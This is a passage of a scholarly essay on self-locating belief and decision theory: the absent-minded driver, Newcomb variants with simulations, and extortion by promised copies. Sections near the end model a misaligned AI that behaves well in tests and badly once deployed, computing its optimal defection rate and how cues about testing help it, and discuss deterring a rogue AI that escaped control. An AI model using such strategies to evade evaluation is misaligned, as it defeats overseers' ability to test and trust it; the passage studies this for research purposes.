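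Piccione and Rubinstein's proof is by contradiction and covers any number of acts. If some act were better than one the agent sometimes takes, she could raise her policy's value by shifting a little probability to it, so the policy couldn't have been optimal. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer sharpened the result in 2022. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner with SIA if and only if the policy's value has no upward slope in the direction of any act. Bad policies can also meet this condition. The result applies only to exact copies, not to predictors who merely resemble the chooser or track her choices.

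### Why self-sampling goes wrong

Piccione and Rubinstein considered a second kind of belief, which matches narrow SSA. The driver assigns a probability to each route he might take, then divides it equally among the intersections on that route. The route has one intersection if he exits at once and two otherwise, so he thinks he is at the first intersection with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

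At p = 2/3 this is 2/3, where SIA gives 3/5. Continuing is worth 2 more than exiting if he is at the first intersection and 3 less if he is at the second, so he expects to gain 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 by continuing, and he abandons the best plan. For a causal halfer who continues with probability p, the advantage of continuing is

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − (p/2) × 3 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p²,

which is zero at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. This is his only ratifiable policy. It is worth 1.316, so he loses less than 0.02 by being a halfer. As the earlier Newcomb cases showed, the loss can be much larger when the number of instances varies more.

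Only credences in SIA's proportions lead a causal reasoner to the better policy for every set of payoffs. Suppose each act has a fixed effect on the outcome, whatever the other instances do. The better policy then depends on whether the sum of f(i) × d(i), the frequencies times the effects, is positive, whereas a causal reasoner uses the sum of her credences times d(i). If her credences aren't proportional to the frequencies, some effects will make one sum positive and the other negative, and she will choose wrongly. A self-sampler can avoid this when the number of instances is certain, because her credences are then proportional to the frequencies. She can also come close to avoiding it by adopting a broad reference class.

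Piccione and Rubinstein had a separate reason for the SIA-like beliefs, which they called "consistent". If the driver repeated the trip many times, 3/5 of his arrivals at an intersection would be at the first one. But they had no firm view about which beliefs were right, and a causal reasoner's success with a set of beliefs is not evidence for them.

### When the instances can't randomise

The theorem requires that each instance can randomise separately. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* uses a game called Three Awakenings to show what can happen when they can't. Beauty wakes on three days with no memory of the other days, and each day she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. No coin is involved, so thirders and halfers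 agree that each day has a probability of 1/3.

Conitzer assumes the causal reasoner is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Pressing Right today then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if that button is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. So she presses Right every day and leaves with $100, when pressing Left every day would have paid her $200.

Always pressing Left isn't ratifiable, but it also isn't the best policy if she can randomise. When she presses Right with probability r each day, her expected payment is 200 + 300r − 1,200r² + 800r³, which peaks at $220.71 when r = 0.146. This policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires. Always pressing Right is also ratifiable, so she could still end up with $100.

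The same applies to the game Shaw used to argue that thirders decide wrongly. On heads, Beauty wakes once and gets $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. On tails, she wakes on four days. She gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses Left on some days and Right on others, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday. Always pressing Left is worth $250 on average, and always pressing Right is worth $200. Shaw doesn't allow randomising. A causal thirder who is sure she presses the same button on every other day, whether that is Left or Right, expects to get $20 more by pressing Right than by pressing Left, so she presses Right and gets $200. The causal halfer presses Left and averages $250.

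If she may randomise, the best policy is to press Left about 91 per cent of the time, which is worth $252.22. The thirder can ratify this policy, but the halfer can't, because he prefers Left whatever he expects to do on the other days. So Shaw's game doesn't count against the theorem, but it shows that a thirder may do worse than a halfer if she can't randomise, and may still settle on always pressing Right if she can.

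### The four pairings

The table compares the four pairings of causal or evidential decision theory with self-indication or self-sampling, in both Newcomb's problem and the driver's problem. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs one simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box regardless of the choice. An evidential reasoner assumes that every instance of her does what she does.

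| Pairing | Newcomb: takes one box if s exceeds | Driver: continues with probability | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.1% | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with narrow SSA | 0.1% | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with narrow SSA | 0.2% | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.05% | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The ex ante threshold in Newcomb's problem is K/M, or 0.1 per cent. The first two pairings therefore match the best policy in both problems, and the other two match it in neither.

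Suppose a world contains n instances, and the effects of their acts simply add up. On average, each instance causes 1/n of the total effect. A causal reasoner counts only what she causes, so she needs a rule that multiplies the weight of this world by n, as SIA does. An evidential reasoner counts the whole effect because she expects the others to act as she does. She therefore needs a rule that leaves the weight unchanged, as narrow SSA does.

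Therefore, in the world with a simulation, a causal halfer attributes only half of M − K to her choice on average, which makes her threshold about twice the ex ante one.

An evidential thirder counts twice. She gives the world with a simulation a double weight because it contains two instances, and each of these takes credit for the full M − K. Her advantage is

[2s × (M − K) − (1 − s) × K]/(1 + s),

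which is positive when s exceeds K/(2M − K), or about 0.05 per cent. If s is 0.075 per cent, a policy of one-boxing gains $750 on average and costs $1,000. The evidential thirder nevertheless expects to gain $499 by taking one box. The mistake grows with the number of simulations. If the predictor would run 1,000 and follow one at random, she takes one box as soon as the probability that he simulates exceeds one in a million. At that point her policy of one-boxing brings in an average of one dollar for the $1,000 it gives up.

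In the driver's problem, the evidential thirder exits too often. The bad outcome, leaving the highway at the first exit, contains only one instance of him, while each of the others contains two. SIA therefore makes the bad outcome seem less likely than it is, so exiting seems safer. The evidential halfer avoids this error. He divides each route's probability among the instances on it, but every instance on a route gets the same payoff, so adding the shares back together gives 4p − 3p², the value he calculated at the bar.

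This also limits the case for SIA. It suits a *causal* reasoner because it makes up for the credit she declines to take. An evidential reasoner does take that credit, so she has reason to avoid SIA.

### Ratifiable policies that aren't optimal

The theorem shows that the best policy is ratifiable, but other policies may be ratifiable too, so a causal thirder won't necessarily adopt the best one. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave a simple example by changing the driver's payoffs so that exiting first is worth 1, exiting second is worth 0, and continuing past both is worth 2. The driver should continue, since nothing else gets him 2.

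Suppose, though, that he expects to exit at every intersection. Then he is certain to be at the first one. If he continues, he will exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gets him 1, so he exits. Dai thought this made the combination of CDT and SIA look crazy.

The value of a policy in this game is 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of 4p − 1. The curve falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.875 at p = 1/4, then rises to 2 at p = 1. Always exiting and always continuing are both ratifiable. Continuing a quarter of the time is also ratifiable, because the curve is flat there, even though it is the worst policy. A driver prefers to continue if he thinks he is more than 25 per cent likely to continue at the other intersection, and to exit if he thinks he is less likely than that.

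SSA doesn't help, because a causal halfer who expects always to exit is also certain he is at the first intersection, and he exits for the same reason. An evidential reasoner avoids this problem because he compares p = 0 with p = 1 as policies for both intersections and chooses the one worth 2.

While still at the bar, a causal reasoner could decide always to continue, and he would have no reason to change his mind on the road. The difficulty arises if he has to decide once he is already driving. He might think that he will pick the best of the ratifiable policies, but whether he is right depends on what the driver at the other intersection will do, which his present act doesn't affect.

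A ratifiable policy can be worse than policies very close to it. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe a forgetful player who earns 5 only if she chooses "left" at one decision and "right" at the next. She cannot tell the two decisions apart. If she expects to choose a third action, "centre", both times, she earns nothing, but her policy is ratifiable because changing only one choice never earns her the 5. She would do better with any policy that sometimes randomises between left and right, however rarely.

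Tewolde and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies for CDT with SIA are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for a possible maximum in constrained optimisation. An agent can therefore look for a ratifiable policy by starting with any policy and repeatedly changing it in whichever direction raises its value. In Dai's game, an agent who did this from p = 0.2 would end up always exiting, while one who started from p = 0.3 would end up always continuing.

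They also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given value is just as hard, so an agent can't avoid the problem by searching only among the ratifiable ones. The same is true of an evidential reasoner who uses a form of narrow SSA, although she has fewer policies to get stuck on. Every policy that is ratifiable for her is also ratifiable for a causal thirder, but the reverse isn't true, as Dai's driver and the player who keeps choosing centre show.

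A causal thirder always has a ratifiable policy to choose, because every finite problem of this kind has a best policy, and that policy is ratifiable. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended this part of Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players. They showed that every finite game has an equilibrium in which the players' instances treat one another's choices as fixed, whereas under older definitions, an equilibrium may not exist when players forget.

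### Do the pairings amount to one theory?

Dai raised his example as an objection to the claim that several decision theories are the same. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose in advance the policy that looks best, and to carry it out whatever she later observes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then an AI alignment researcher, studied agents who act repeatedly and remember nothing but their current observation. She found that a causal reasoner with SIA can follow any policy that UDT picks, which some people abbreviated as "UDT = CDT + SIA". Oesterheld then pointed out that a similar result holds for EDT with SSA.

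Abram Demski combined the two results in his post *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). He acknowledged that UDT's policies are only a subset of those a causal thirder can follow, since UDT can coordinate an agent's instances and the causal thirder can't. But he argued that all three are equivalent, setting aside UDT 1.1, a later version that chooses the whole plan for every possible observation at once. On this view, the right self-locating rule depends on whether one prefers CDT or EDT.

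A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes helped draw Demski to the idea. The small box contains $100, and the large one contains either $1,000 or nothing. The predictor simulates the chooser looking at two full boxes. If the simulation takes only the large box, he shows the real chooser two full boxes. Otherwise, he shows her an empty large box. A chooser who sees two full boxes and believes what she sees takes both, whether she reasons causally or evidentially. But if she might be the simulation, seeing a full box doesn't prove that it contains money.

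Suppose she expects to take only the large box when she sees that both are full. The simulation and the real chooser then both see full boxes, so q is 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box gets the real chooser $1,000 instead of $100, and if she is real, it costs her $100. One-boxing is better by 1/2 × $900 − 1/2 × $100 = $400. If she instead expects to take both, the real chooser never sees a full large box, so she must be the simulation, and taking one box would gain the real chooser $1,000. She takes one box in either case, provided she is willing to doubt that what she sees is real. SIA and SSA agree here because the predictor certainly runs one simulation.

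Dai objected that the three theories are not equally good at coordinating an agent's instances, and he ranked UDT 1.0 first, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA last. An agent using CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even with instances who observe the same thing, as the driver who always exits does. An agent using EDT with SSA can coordinate with those instances but not with instances who observe something different. UDT 1.0 can probably coordinate with both, although Dai thought that some cases require UDT 1.1.

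An evidential self-sampler can keep a worse policy because she evaluates her choice in each room separately instead of comparing whole plans. Suppose the predictor instead runs one simulation in a red room and one in a blue room, fills the opaque box only if both take one box, and then puts the real chooser in a blue room. She starts out planning to take both boxes in either room. In the blue room, she expects the other blue-room instance to choose as she does, but the red-room simulation would still take both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty and taking one box would cost her $1,000. In the red room, she knows she is a simulation, and her choice makes no difference as long as the blue-room simulation takes both boxes. She has no reason to change her choice in either room, so she leaves with $1,000. Someone who compared whole plans would take one box in both rooms and get $1,000,000.

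Demski accepted the ranking and added a note to his post saying the equation is wrong. He later wrote that he no longer endorses the direction the post recommends, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

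## How does the cost of simulating affect the choice?

Simulating a person's deliberation would take a great deal of computing, which the predictor has to pay for. Suppose each simulation costs him k, and his only aim is to get a causal reasoner to take one box while spending as little as possible. He simulates some players, and one simulation drawn at random decides what goes into the box. He fills everyone else's box without examining those players. The players know how often he simulates.

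### The cheapest frequency

If the predictor runs N simulations for a player with probability s, at a cost of k each, he spends sNk per player on average. The smallest s that works is the threshold worked out earlier. Under SIA this threshold is 0.1 per cent for every N, so he spends just over 0.001Nk per player, and the cheapest plan is to run one simulation for about one player in a thousand. Under narrow SSA the threshold is 0.2 per cent with one simulation and rises with N.

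| Simulations, if any | Cost per player against SIA | Cost per player against narrow SSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001k | 0.002k |
| 10 | 0.01k | 0.109k |
| 100 | 0.1k | 9.18k |
| 1,000 | 1k | 500.5k |

If a simulation costs $10,000, he can keep thirders one-boxing for about $10 a player and halfers for about $20.

Simulating a player more than once doesn't help the predictor against a thirder. Her credence that she is a simulation depends only on sN, the average number of simulations per player, so a given budget produces the same credence however he spends it. But if he simulates her ten times, each simulation has only a tenth of the influence that a single one would have. Against a halfer, simulating fewer players more times each also lowers the credence. If he spends 0.01k per player by simulating one player in a hundred once, her credence is 0.5 per cent. If he simulates one in a thousand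 ten times, it is 0.09 per cent.

Extra simulations can backfire on the predictor. Suppose he simulates one player in 200, once each, and everyone takes one box. If he instead runs ten simulations of each of those players and uses one at random, he pays ten times as much and the thirders still take one box. The halfers, however, would now take one box only if he simulated at least 1.09 per cent of players. He simulates 0.5 per cent, so they switch to taking both.

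A unanimity rule avoids some of this waste if each instance expects the others to one-box. The thirder's threshold then depends on sN, so the predictor spends about 0.001k against a thirder, whatever N is. Against a halfer, the predictor spends (N + 1)k/1,001, so one simulation is still cheapest.

This frugal predictor would have a perfect record if everyone took one box, even though he simulated only one player in a thousand. But he would be wrong about nearly every two-boxer. Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of player, so this isn't his version of Newcomb's problem. Here a small chance of being simulated is enough to deter players from taking both boxes.

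### Why run several?

A predictor who wants to be right has a better reason to run several simulations. Suppose a chooser randomises, taking one box with probability 0.9 and two boxes otherwise. One simulation matches the real choice 82 per cent of the time, since both take one box with probability 0.81 and both take two with probability 0.01. If the predictor runs three and follows the majority, he is right 87.8 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 89.98 per cent. He can't do better than 90 per cent, because he can't foresee how the real chooser's randomising will turn out.

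Running ten simulations and using one at random leaves his accuracy at 82 per cent, so the extra simulations help only if he combines them. How many he should run depends on k. If a correct prediction is worth A to him, going from one simulation to three is worthwhile when k is below 2.9 per cent of A, but going from three to eleven is worthwhile only when k is below about 0.28 per cent of A.

The figures are better for Neal's predictor, who runs several simulations because each is unreliable. The real choice may then be quite settled, and only the simulations vary. If each one is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 99.97 per cent. (Errors from a single faulty brain scan would not be independent, and repeating the simulation wouldn't remove them.)

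### A simulator with something at stake

The calculation above assumed that the frugal predictor keeps simulating at his announced frequency. But once everybody takes one box, he would save money by not simulating anyone, and players who realised this would take both boxes.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) drops the assumption that simulation is free. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her $100,000 as well as the $50,000 gain. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away. Then Bobble shares some of the source code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

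In one equilibrium nothing improves, because Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating. In the other, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble instructs the AI to defect 7 per cent of the time. These probabilities leave each side indifferent between its two options. Bobble gets $25,000 for certain by cooperating, and $150,000 by defecting only if Alice trusts blindly, so the two are worth the same when she does that one time in six. Alice loses $100,000 if she trusts blindly and the AI defects, so detecting a 7 per cent chance of defection is worth $7,000 to her, which is what simulating costs.

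Cheaper simulation therefore doesn't make Alice simulate more. If the price falls to $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, and the defection rate falls to 1 per cent. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that as the cost changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same except at a finite number of breakpoints, while the simulated player's strategy changes in proportion to the cost. The frugal predictor's frequency, K/M, doesn't depend on k either.

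If Alice could commit herself to simulating slightly more than five times in six, Bobble would always cooperate and she would gain about $19,170 on average, compared with $16,250 in the equilibrium. Without a commitment she can't stick to that plan, because if Bobble always cooperated she would rather skip the simulation and save the $7,000.

Simulation can also do harm. In another of their games, two people would both profit from a joint business, but afterwards one could simulate the other's choice of password and empty the account. If simulating is cheap, the potential victim foresees the theft and refuses the deal, so both would prefer simulation to be expensive.

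This analysis needs no anthropic assumption. Bobble chooses the AI's instructions once, from outside, and never considers whether it is itself a simulation. The simulated AI must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or unable to act on it, but the analysis doesn't specify its credence that it is in one. Kovařík and colleagues note that the literature on Newcomb's problem usually takes the predictor's behaviour as fixed. They treat it as a choice, and take the simulated side's reasoning for granted.

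They also assume that the simulation reveals the result of any coin the AI tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities, which is closer to what a predictor can find out about a chooser who randomises. Given her payoffs, Alice trusts an AI that cooperates at least 80 per cent of the time, her break-even point. Bobble would therefore cooperate exactly 80 per cent of the time, which is worth $50,000 to it. Alice would gain nothing from the deal to cover the cost of the simulation, so she has no reason to buy it.

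### Trial runs for an AI nobody trusts

In Alice's case, the simulation reveals what the AI is about to do. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies trial runs that give the principal, the person in charge, only a sample of the AI's behaviour. She doesn't know whether her AI shares her aims. She runs N tests that look exactly like the real task, erases the AI's memory between them, and deploys it if it behaves well in every one.

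A misaligned AI gets R if it is deployed and behaves badly, −1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and 0 if she never deploys it. If it behaves well with probability p each time, it expects

p^N × (R − (R + 1)p),

which is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 1, this gives:

| Tests | Behaves well each time | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
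| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make the AI behave better on each occasion, because it is more likely to be in a test, and they also make it more likely to be caught. Extra simulations are useful here because the principal is trying to find out which kind of AI she has. The frugal predictor already knew his players were causal reasoners and only had to get them to behave as he wanted.

Chen and colleagues cap the number of tests but don't assign them a cost. A cost per test would soon limit how many the tester runs. Suppose good behaviour is worth 1 to her, bad behaviour is worth −1, and she thinks the AI is as likely to be misaligned as not. With no tests, her expected value is 0. The first test raises it to 0.4375, the second adds 0.044 and the third adds 0.012. If each test costs 0.02, she should stop at two.

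An AI that had some evidence about whether it was being tested would have to be tested more times. If R = 1 and the AI gets a signal that reads "test" or "deployment" and is right 90 per cent of the time in both settings, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that the tester needs at least 21 tests before a misaligned AI will behave well on seeing "deployment". If the signal is right 99 per cent of the time during tests, the tester needs at least 223. The tester can still catch nearly every misaligned AI by running enough tests, as long as no signal rules out a test.

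Unlike the trust game, this model depends on how the AI reasons about its own position. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI follows the plan that is best when judged in advance, and point out that CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA both allow this. They work out the case with noisy signals under CDT with SIA and get the same answer as the advance calculation. Under CDT with narrow SSA the answer would differ; with one test and R = 1, the AI behaves well about 31 per cent of the time instead of 25. When the AI fails the test there is only one instance of it, and SSA doesn't discount that case for having fewer instances, so the AI is more confident than a thirder that it is in the test. This leaves the AI slightly worse off and the principal slightly better off. Chen and colleagues suggest that a principal might even choose an AI for such a mismatch, for example one that combines EDT with SIA.

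The principal could also leave the AI's memory intact and randomise the number of tests. This works if she can commit to a plan in advance, but otherwise the tests are worthless. At some stage her plan would require her to deploy an AI that she knows will behave badly if it is misaligned, and she would back out unless she already trusted it enough to deploy it untested. If the AI forgets each test, she can screen out misaligned AIs without commitment.

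*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses the same kind of model with 1,000 tests. The AI's policy is chosen in advance to maximise its expected payoff, so self-locating belief doesn't come up. Suppose the AI loses only a thousandth as much by behaving well in deployment as it would gain by behaving badly. By the model's formula, it behaves well about 99.8 per cent of the time, and the tests still catch it in about 86 per cent of cases.

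### If she doesn't know what a simulation costs

Now suppose the chooser knows the predictor's habits but not the price of computing. She thinks it as likely that computing is cheap and he runs 1,000 simulations of her as that it is too expensive and he runs none. There are 1,001 people in her situation in the first case and one in the second. Her odds that computing is cheap are therefore 1,001 to 1 under SIA, but stay even under narrow SSA.

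SIA's answer has a practical advantage for a causal reasoner. If one simulation drawn at random determines the forecast, the case is the same as the earlier one, where the halfer gave up the better policy for an expected gain of one dollar. The thirder takes one box and expects to gain $996.

But the thirder has become 99.9 per cent sure that computing is cheap because somebody offered her two boxes, without looking at any evidence about hardware or electricity costs. If an engineer told her that the evidence was evenly balanced, she would have to agree and still conclude that computing was almost certainly cheap. This is the presumptuous philosopher problem again, in a case where someone could look up the answer.

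When only the real chooser collects or pays on a bet, the causal halfer's even odds on the cost of computing can lead her to bet badly, while the thirder's extreme belief does no harm, even though the halfer's odds seem more sensible. Suppose every instance is offered a bet that wins $1 if computing is prohibitively expensive and loses $100 if it is cheap. The thirder thinks "I am real and computing is cheap" exactly as likely as "I am real and computing is prohibitively expensive", so she treats the bet as one at even odds and refuses. The causal halfer thinks the second is 1,001 times as likely as the first, so she accepts and expects to gain about 45 cents, although judged in advance the bet loses $49.50 on average. An evidential halfer would refuse, because she expects the real chooser to accept whenever she does.

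The strength of the thirder's belief that computing is cheap also depends on how much the predictor simulates her when it is. If he only wants her to take one box, he has no reason to run 1,000 simulations. He can simulate her once with probability just over 0.2 per cent if computing is cheap, and never if it isn't. That probability allows for her uncertainty about the price. Her odds in favour of cheap computing are then about 1.002 to 1.

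The case is different if the predictor has a fixed budget. Suppose he always spends $1,000 on simulating her, and she is 99 per cent sure that a simulation costs $1,000 and 1 per cent sure that it costs $1. SIA raises her probability for the $1 price from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. The number of simulations is proportional to 1/k, so a thirder's beliefs depend heavily on the lowest price she is willing to consider. Here the shift doesn't affect her choice, because he simulates her at either price and uses one simulation at random. A halfer leaves the probability at 1 per cent, and both take one box.

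## Can promised simulations buy or extort cooperation?

A thirder's credence that she is a simulation rises with the number of simulations she thinks someone might run. So anyone who wants something from her could try promising to run many, though in the best-known case of this kind one copy is enough.

### Dr. Evil

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never misleads anyone. The PDF says it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup acts as if to surrender within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

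The PDF can't harm the real Dr. Evil. But he can't tell whether he is the real Dr. Evil or Dup, so Elga thinks he should give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and surrender, since his plans aren't worth that risk of torture. Unlike the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem, Dup doesn't need to care about anyone else to have a reason to cooperate, because surrendering saves him from torture.

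Elga's indifference principle supports the even split because it gives equal credence to predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. He limits the principle to a single world because it would be absurd to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat in a very different world as to be yourself. SIA and SSA both satisfy the principle (as long as the reference class includes Dup), so Dr. Evil surrenders whether he is a thirder or a halfer. SIA and SSA give different answers only if he is unsure whether the PDF has made any duplicates.

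Elga argues for the principle with a thought experiment about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In one version, both men wake. In another, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other man stays in a coma. Elga says that whoever wakes in the coma version has learned nothing about the coin, because Al knew that someone would wake feeling just as he does, so his credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent.

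This determines how confident Al should be that he is Al when both men wake. Call that credence a. Then "heads, and I am Al" has probability 0.1a, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − a). When Al wakes in the coma version, he in effect learns that one of these is true. His credence in heads then stays at 10 per cent only if a is 1/2.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that the coma step is circular, because only someone who already accepts the even split has a reason to keep heads at 10 per cent. If Al had started with a = 0.9, each of the two possibilities would have had probability 0.09, and he would put heads at 50 per cent on waking. Elga could answer that Al would then know before going to sleep that whoever woke would put heads at 50 per cent, although the coin has only a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. I find that a strong reply, but it relies on how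 often wakers are right, and someone who trusts his memory of being Al may not care whether the duplicate is right.

*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability, but Al simply doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate. Weatherson would let Al's credence that he is Al be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1, and use the same range for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without setting either at 1/2. Al's credence in heads can then become vague when he wakes in the coma version, because he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and he had no definite probability for being Al.

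Weatherson also shows that indifference leads to trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr. Evil gives each one a serial number. Equal credence means that each number has probability zero, although the duplicate is certain to have some number, so the probabilities don't add up as they should. (This is a different problem from an infinite *expected* number of simulations, where every possible number is finite.)

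If Weatherson is right about ranges, Dr. Evil's credence that he is a duplicate may be too indefinite to settle whether he should surrender. If the range reaches down to zero, it would be permissible for him to ignore the letter, but complying wouldn't be a mistake.

### The price of compliance

Suppose a buyer wants an agent to do something that costs her c. With probability s he can run copies of her, in which case he runs N of them and pays r to each one that complies. Otherwise there is only one real agent, and if she complies, she bears the cost and gets nothing. Each instance cares only about her own payoff.

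- Under SIA, the copies have a total weight of sN and the real agent has a weight of 1 − s. She complies when sNr exceeds (1 − s)c.
- Under narrow SSA, each world keeps its prior probability however many people it contains. She complies when sr exceeds (1 − s)c.

N appears only in the thirder's condition. However small s is, the buyer can make up for it by promising more copies, and he needs just over (1 − s)c/(sr) of them. If each copy costs him k in all, including the reward, his expected outlay is

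s × N × k = (1 − s) × kc/r,

which is close to kc/r whenever s is small. In the table, complying costs the agent $1,000, the reward is $100 and each copy costs the buyer $110.

| Probability that he can run copies | Copies needed | Expected outlay | Bill if he can run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | $990 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 990 | $1,089 | $108,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | $1,099 | $1.1 million |
| One in a million | 10 million | $1,100 | $1.1 billion |

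No number of copies would persuade a halfer at these prices unless s were above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The thirder is more expensive to manipulate than she looks. Her condition for cooperating depends only on the total payout Nr, whose expected value must exceed her expected loss. A buyer who values a dollar as much as she does therefore can't get her to give up $1,000 for much less than $1,000.

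He can buy a halfer's cooperation for about the same price by promising all the money to one copy. If s is 0.1 per cent, a single reward of just over $999,000 is enough, and his expected outlay is about $999, slightly less than he would pay for 9,990 copies of a thirder. So the halfer's resistance to large numbers of copies protects her only when there is a limit to how much one copy can gain. There often is such a limit, because a copy may want only to survive, or may benefit little from a second million.

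A halfer with a broad reference class has less protection. If her class also contains O people who are outside the game in either case, being in the game is evidence for the world with N copies, and she behaves as if there were N(1 + O)/(N + O) copies. This number can't exceed 1 + O. If her class includes everyone now alive, that limit makes a difference only when there are billions of copies.

Whether the thirder makes a mistake by complying depends on whose welfare counts. If we add up the payoffs to all instances, the value of complying, judged in advance, is sNr − (1 − s)c, which is positive exactly when the thirder complies. The copies are real beneficiaries on this view, and a halfer who refuses deprives them of their money. If we instead average the payoffs within each world, complying is worth sr − (1 − s)c, and the halfer is right. If only the real agent's money counts, nobody should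 ever comply. So anyone who argues that the thirder is being exploited has to assume that a copy's gains matter less than a real person's, or that gains to many people shouldn't be added up.

### Threats are cheaper

Threats cost the buyer less than rewards, because a reward must be paid when it works and a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. If each copy costs $10 to run and faces a punishment as bad as losing $100, it still takes 9,990 copies to persuade the thirder when s is 0.1 per cent, but the buyer's expected outlay falls from $1,099 to about $100. If the punishment is a hundred times worse, 100 copies are enough, and he can get her to give up $1,000 at an expected cost of about $1.

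Narrow SSA gives some protection here too, because a halfer would ignore the $10,000 punishment however many copies faced it. But she would give in to a threat to punish a single copy if the punishment were worse than losing $999,000, as torture may well be. If there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be for her, an extortionist can threaten a worse one instead of simulating more copies.

Counting the copies' welfare settles the case for accepting rewards, but not for giving in to threats. Once the threat has been made, complying spares the copies. But an extortionist who expected a refusal might never create them, so a policy of refusing could be better for everyone. A causal reasoner who has already received the threat gives this no weight, because refusing can't affect whether it was made.

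Elga worried that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 200 of them, his probability of being Dup would fall to 1/202. The PDF could reply with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga says he is "not entirely comfortable" with a principle that lets the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race".

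Halfers can't avoid this race, because all the brains exist in one world.

### One prize for a thousand copies

When a thirder complies in the purchase model, her instances benefit as a group. But an earlier example showed that under the unanimity rule in Newcomb's problem, where each simulated chooser wants the real one to get the money, she can adopt a policy that is bad by every instance's own standard.

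Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 simulations with probability 0.0001 and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. A policy of one-boxing then gains $100 on average but gives up $1,000. For a thirder who expects every other instance to take one box, however, q is 1/11, and one-boxing looks better to her by $90,000. A halfer with the same expectation would still take both boxes.

The buyer in the earlier model had to pay every copy separately, so increasing N cost him more. Here one prize gives the same incentive as a thousand. Each simulation correctly thinks that she could lose the million by taking both boxes, and the thirder adds up these thousand chances as if there were a thousand millions. The predictor saves $900 per player, less an average simulation cost of 0.1k.

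She can escape if she doubts that the other instances will one-box. Since all 999 have to comply, one-boxing is better for her only when each of them does so with a probability above about 99.5 per cent. So the predictor needs players who already expect one another to one-box, perhaps because they have read that it is rational.

### Proposals to deter or pay a future AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people could use simulations to restrain an AI that escaped human control. His example is an AI that wants only to complete a certain calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Years beforehand, someone publicly promises that if friendly AI arrives instead, they will ask it to recreate the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it finishes; otherwise,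 they will let it complete the calculation. The real rogue AI, having read the promise, can't be sure that it isn't the copy.

This AI fits the case where numbers matter, because a copy can gain nothing beyond the finished calculation. The AI also has little to lose by sparing the Earth if it can do the calculation elsewhere.

In a December 2007 blog post, Nelson listed ways this could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be simulated, or its designers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. An AI that reasoned evidentially might create many copies of itself, which would restart Elga's brain race. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible. Later that month, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted that Elga's paper made a similar argument about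 humans, and guessed that Elga himself wouldn't be deterred.

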